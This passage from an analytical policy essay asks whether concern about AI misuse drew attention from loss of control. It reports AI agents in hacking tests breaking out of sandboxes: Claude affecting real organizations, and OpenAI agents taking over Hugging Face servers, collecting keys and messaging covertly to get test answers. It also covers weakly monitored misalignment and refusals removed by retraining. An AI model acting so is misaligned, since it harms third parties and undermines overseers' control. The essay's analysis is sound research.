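In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again discussed misuse and loss of control together. He wrote that whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train and inspect it. He then proposed principles for legislation. A member of Congress could support rules on developers because of either danger.

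### Ability or premises

The year's events support the claim that a government can act forcefully on misuse while rejecting the idea of AI takeover. Lutnick signed the June letter, while Trump and Vance made the September remarks, but all three served in the same administration and none of them seems to have seen a contradiction. The two positions are consistent because M1 to M4 do not depend on T1 to T5.

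The misuse argument has fewer doubtful premises than the takeover argument, but that may not be why officials acted. It had this advantage for years before the strongest federal action came in 2026. Comparing four warnings suggests another explanation.

| Warning | Evidence when companies gave it | Federal response |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: GPT-2 could produce fake news and spam | Text that became incoherent after a few paragraphs | No restriction |
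| 2023: AI could soon help make biological weapons | A study that Amodei outlined and offered to explain in private | Duties to report training and tests, later rescinded |
| April 2026: Mythos could help hackers | A model that could complete simulated attacks on company networks | Early government access, then a forced withdrawal |
| September 2026: AI agents could escape control | Agents that had attacked real systems without instructions to do so | A voluntary accord |

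The first three warnings all use the misuse argument, so the number of premises can't explain why the government responded to them differently. The government did more as the evidence for M3 improved. The June order offers a closer comparison, because the same administration had accepted warnings about both hacking and biological weapons a year earlier. The order's test for new models covered hacking, where models could already carry out whole attacks, but not biology, where the largest trial had found no clear benefit to novices. This suggests that the evidence made the difference but doesn't prove it, because officials may have thought that other policies already covered biology.

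The fourth warning fits less well. Agents had caused a real incident outside the laboratory, which is in some ways stronger evidence than a simulated attack, yet Washington responded less strongly. Perhaps officials did not see the incident as evidence for T3 and T4, since one can blame a badly secured test without believing that machines will seek power. If so, the doubtful premises still mattered, because they affected what people concluded from the incident.

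Acting on hacking was also easier than acting on takeover. Withdrawing two models inconvenienced one company and its customers for less than three weeks, and officials could describe it as keeping a weapon from China. Amodei was asking a government that wanted to beat China to help slow down the whole American industry, and eventually to negotiate with Beijing. Even an official who fully accepted the takeover argument might have balked at those steps.

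## 2023–2026: Did misuse draw attention from loss of control?

The misuse argument persuaded officials who would not act on takeover, so institutions may have given misuse staff, money and rules that would otherwise have gone to preventing loss of control. The opposite of this displacement claim is that work on misuse produced things that later helped against both dangers, such as government teams that test models and agreements that let outsiders see a model early. Amodei expected something like this in 2023, when he told senators that nearer risks could serve as practice for more distant ones.

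The displacement claim is true only if loss of control gets less attention in total than it would have without the misuse argument. Its share of attention can't settle the dispute, because the share can fall while the total rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would spend £20 million a year on AI risk if it had never heard the misuse argument, including £16 million on loss of control. After hearing the argument, it instead spends £100 million, including £20 million on loss of control. The share for loss of control is 20% instead of 80%, but its funding is £4 million higher.

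| | If misuse took resources away | If misuse built shared resources |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes | Work on loss of control shrinks or never starts | Teams that test for misuse also study loss of control |
| Company rules | Only misuse leads to costly, binding safeguards | Procedures for misuse spread to AI that acts by itself |
| Incidents | New rules cover only human attackers | Misuse tests reveal AI acting without permission |

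### Institutes and evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't fit well with the claim that misuse drew attention from loss of control. After changing its name in February 2025, it put weapons, hacking and crime first, but its research agenda that spring also covered alignment and "control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if its goals are wrong. In July it joined companies, charities and other governments in launching the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research.

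The American center fits the claim better, because its 2025 instructions emphasized hacking and weapons and did not list loss of control. But the Trump administration also dropped work on misinformation, and its leaders ridiculed the idea of AI takeover, so it might have ignored loss of control even if nobody had made the misuse argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did much of the outside scrutiny of loss of control. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, not out of work on misuse, and it first tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR has also announced new funding for work on autonomous abilities, self-improvement, monitoring and AI incidents. Akinai (2026) reported on a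 Japanese news site that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

Six people is few for a company of Anthropic's size, but the arrangement shows that concern about loss of control could produce its own institutions. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that people worried about takeover needed the misuse argument to get any testing done.

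### Weapons rules and misalignment rules

Company rules give the displacement claim more support, at least until 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger protections as its models become more capable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that the policy had so far taken effect mainly because people might misuse models to do serious harm. By then the company had added filters to Claude Opus 4 to block some dangerous biology. Bowman and colleagues assessed whether Anthropic's models might act harmfully of their own accord, and found the risk very low but not negligible. They described this work as practice for duties that the policy might impose later.

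By August 2026 Anthropic was writing far more about misalignment. More than 65 of the 186 pages in its *Risk Report* (2026) cover the subject. The report divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the company's reasoning on misalignment more formal than its reasoning on weapons or automated research.

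Anthropic's argument about misalignment is long partly because no single measurement could replace it, so the extra detail doesn't mean that Anthropic understood misalignment better. For weapons, the company can measure whether novices write better plans with a model's help, choose a threshold and install a filter, but for misalignment it has to argue that a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

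Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed this argument on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

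This was a fairly light review, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, the result is worrying, because reassurance that depends on models' limited ability gets weaker with each new one. The problem was not new, since METR had disagreed with Anthropic in March, mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

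The evidence about weapons was also incomplete. Anthropic never published the marking scheme for its 2025 trial of weapons plans. In August 2026 it disclosed that its filters had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". But engineers who know about a gap in a filter can say when it opened and close it, whereas they have no comparable way to find out whether a model's goals are wrong.

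Anthropic also made firmer promises about its customers than about itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin complained that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The other, a new version of its scaling policy, had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. As evidence that Anthropic made real sacrifices for safety, he cited its "very strong biological safeguards", among other things, and said it had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

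Loss of control could begin inside a company, before any customer has used the model. The claim that misuse drew attention from this risk therefore roughly predicts costly protections against customers and flexible rules for internal use. But a company in a race also has commercial reasons to keep its internal rules flexible, and it would have those reasons even if nobody had raised concerns about terrorists.

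A rule more closely related to loss of control took effect in November 2026. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Amodei feared that this acceleration could outpace people's ability to control AI. In May, METR had written that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from such acceleration was very low. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and on November 5 it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

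Misuse thresholds can also slow development. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August after internal tests found significant progress in coding and hacking. *X-Risk Weekly* describes this progress as crossing a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Most earlier misuse rules applied when a model was released to the public. A pause during development also gives researchers time to check whether a model might use the same hacking skills without anyone's permission.

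### When hacking tests went wrong

Some of the most useful evidence about loss of control came from tests for misuse. To test how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, AISI asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the safeguards that stop the public from using such models to hack were off. AISI reported the incident in August, and in October Anthropic published a study of what the model's behavior revealed about its alignment, alongside an independent report.

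Anthropic found four more break-ins, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and later identified the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. Without a program of hacking tests, Anthropic would have had fewer transcripts to search and probably less reason to search them.

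The same misuse testing program helped cause the incidents, because testers had given capable models hacking tasks, removed their safeguards and failed to isolate the models. Its evidence about loss of control therefore came partly from small examples that it had helped create.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also began as a hacking test. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face probably had the test's solutions. They took over a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant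 to isolate from one another exchanged 70,000 messages in a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Some observers think these incidents are weak evidence about AI goals. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. Anthropic similarly told Congress in a letter that its own incidents resulted from misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. The explanation fits Anthropic's four cases fairly well, since the testers had told Claude that none of its targets were real. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, because the agents went looking for a real company's systems. Better isolation would have stopped them but not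 changed what they were trying to do.

This disagreement suggests a subtler kind of displacement. Officials who have learned to think of AI risk as a computer security problem may treat a model's escape as a security lapse and fix the lapse without examining the model.

### Laws for human attackers

No human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was largely written with only human attackers in mind. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that it rests on the assumption that a person intended the break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that a human who did what the agents did would probably have broken the law. But prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

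Lawyers disagreed about whether that rules out a case against the company. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the act as it stands. The attorney Elimu Kajunju thought only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance, because after several incidents every developer knows what its agents might do. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in them.

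No court had decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in by itself, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. An appeals court ruled in August on AI agents that entered Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who operate AI agents. Bailey doubted that changing the act would help, since such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

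Congress passed the act in 1986, decades before anyone argued about misuse of language models, so those arguments can't explain why the act assumes a human attacker. Trump's June 2026 order is better evidence that misuse drew attention from loss of control, because it was new, dealt with AI and hacking, and assumed a human attacker in its section on crime. Weeks later, AI agents broke into a company although nobody was using them for that purpose.

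State AI laws had a different gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article that makes this point and concludes that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the attack. The company had also not disclosed two incidents in May until outside researchers discovered them. In those incidents, its agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers.

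California's SB 53 explicitly covers AI that commits serious crimes by itself or evades control, but the attack was too small, and perhaps not deceptive in the way the law requires, to count. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this failure a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, defined reportable incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Newsom vetoed that bill, so the gap resulted more from the fight over how heavily to regulate companies than from greater concern about misuse.

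Laws that don't depend on anyone's intentions worked better. Under British and European rules, a breach of personal data is reportable even if there is no human attacker, according to HSF Kramer. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relied on this provision when it sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law on September 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In November California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

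### Do worries compete?

The displacement claim assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Critics such as Bender had long made the reverse complaint, that stories about extinction distract people from bias, job losses and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this was true of the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

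Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks of AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

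Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, although later results were weaker. If worry were a fixed quantity, those ratings should have fallen. People in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

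One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to look significant by chance even if no effect existed. They therefore used a stricter standard, which this result just missed (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, and the difference was not significant. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

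The experiments did not test whether fear of bioterrorism reduces concern about loss of control. The group that read about immediate harms comes closer to such a test, but it read about bias and unemployment as well as misuse such as faked pornography, and Hoes and Gilardi concentrated on the group that read about catastrophe. Still, the results make it less plausible that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that discusses the study, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

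That conclusion is too strong for governments, which have limited money, staff and time. A participant who spends a few minutes reading five headlines may become more worried about one risk without worrying less about another. But a minister who can hire only one more specialist has to choose between a virologist and someone who studies AI goals, and a legislature has time for only a few AI bills.

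### When models obey

Even with unlimited money, a remedy for either misuse or loss of control could make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue this about AGI in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they define AGI as AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. They think a less severe version of the problem may apply to existing systems.

In the narrow technical sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so for its own purposes. But if such a system were fully aligned with one group of people, that group could use it to dominate everyone else, because it would give no weight to other people's goals. So anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could take over should also believe that whoever controlled an aligned one could.

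Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think there may be ways out of the dilemma. If the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough to leave humanity in control but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans reliably. They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its users' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the system adapts as those goals change. Static alignment makes catastrophic misuse harder because plans with many steps tend to change along the way, but it can also decay into misalignment.

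The trade-off is easier to see in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. Developers typically aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everybody, including a terrorist asking about pathogens. Training it to be harmless is supposed to make it refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them while leaving the model helpful and honest.

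The danger depends on what access people have to a model. Anyone who can chat with it can try to talk it out of its refusals, but retraining it requires access to its training tools, and some techniques for changing its internal activity directly require the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider releasing the weights publicly the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of such misuse, and they recommend making models harder to manipulate, using control methods and, especially, good governance.

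The conflict seems milder for today's models than this suggests. Companies would train chatbots to be helpful even if no one feared takeover, because customers pay for help, so alignment researchers are responsible for only part of the added danger. People can also misuse a misaligned model, since one that sometimes cheats for its own ends can still give accurate advice about a virus. But the argument does explain why success in preventing takeover would probably make the misuse argument more important.

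### Concentration of power

The usual ways of preventing misuse also determine who gets the most capable AI. A developer that keeps its weights secret and vets its customers retains abilities that it denies to others. Under Trump's June order, the government and the developer together choose which outsiders see a new model early. These measures make sense against a malicious outsider, but they give more power to the people who run the company or the government.

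Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that people in control of an aligned AGI could take power covertly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. They doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. A filter on a public chatbot does not address this risk, because the designers can change the model or use an unfiltered version, and someone who stole the weights could do much the same.

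The argument that misuse justifies restricting access to AI also supports restricting the companies and governments that control it. M1 requires people who want to do great harm, and many rulers have wanted to. M2 requires that they lack some ability. Would-be tyrants have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of these subordinates refuse. An AI system that did the work of these subordinates would remove that obstacle (M3).

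Open release would spread the power more widely but would also give the models to terrorists. The "resilience" that Narayanan and Kapoor favor is attractive partly because nobody needs a monopoly on AI to improve email filters or vaccines. But resilience may not be enough against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

### Biosecurity without AI

Some biosecurity specialists complain that AI itself distracts people from ordinary biological dangers. CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, warns that focusing only on AI may draw attention away from existing gaps in biosecurity. Its analysts write that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. They recommend monitoring certain materials and training researchers better, because a design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. They also say that existing American policies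 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous do not clearly define which research counts.

A government that spends its biosecurity budget on testing chatbots and neglects unsafe laboratories may prevent fewer deaths than it could have. But alarm about AI also helped ordinary biosecurity. Screening DNA orders, which CSET cites as a useful barrier, gained support in both Biden's AI executive order and Trump's AI plan. Screening stops a dangerous order whether or not the buyer has used AI. Neither side has shown how much money or staff time moved in either direction.

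### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe a world in which governments took AI seriously but never heard the misuse argument. Comparing Britain with the United States helps a little, but their politics also differ. Comparing 2023 with 2026 helps even less, because AI models improved enormously in between. Better models can raise spending on both misuse and loss of control, even if each draws some attention or money away from the other.

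A good test would start with annual budgets and staff numbers since 2023, divided between misuse and loss of control. Public figures are too incomplete for that, and the division would often be arbitrary. For example, AISI's test of Mythos 5 began as a misuse test but had become an alignment case by the end.

It would also help to know which proposals institutions rejected. Misuse can draw attention from loss of control only among people who might otherwise have worked on loss of control. An official who considers takeover science fiction is unlikely to be one of them. Displacement is much more likely among donors, researchers and companies that accept both arguments and have to choose between them, as Amodei did when he asked the Senate to concentrate on misuse. Their grant decisions, job advertisements and abandoned drafts would be better evidence than more speeches about AI takeover.
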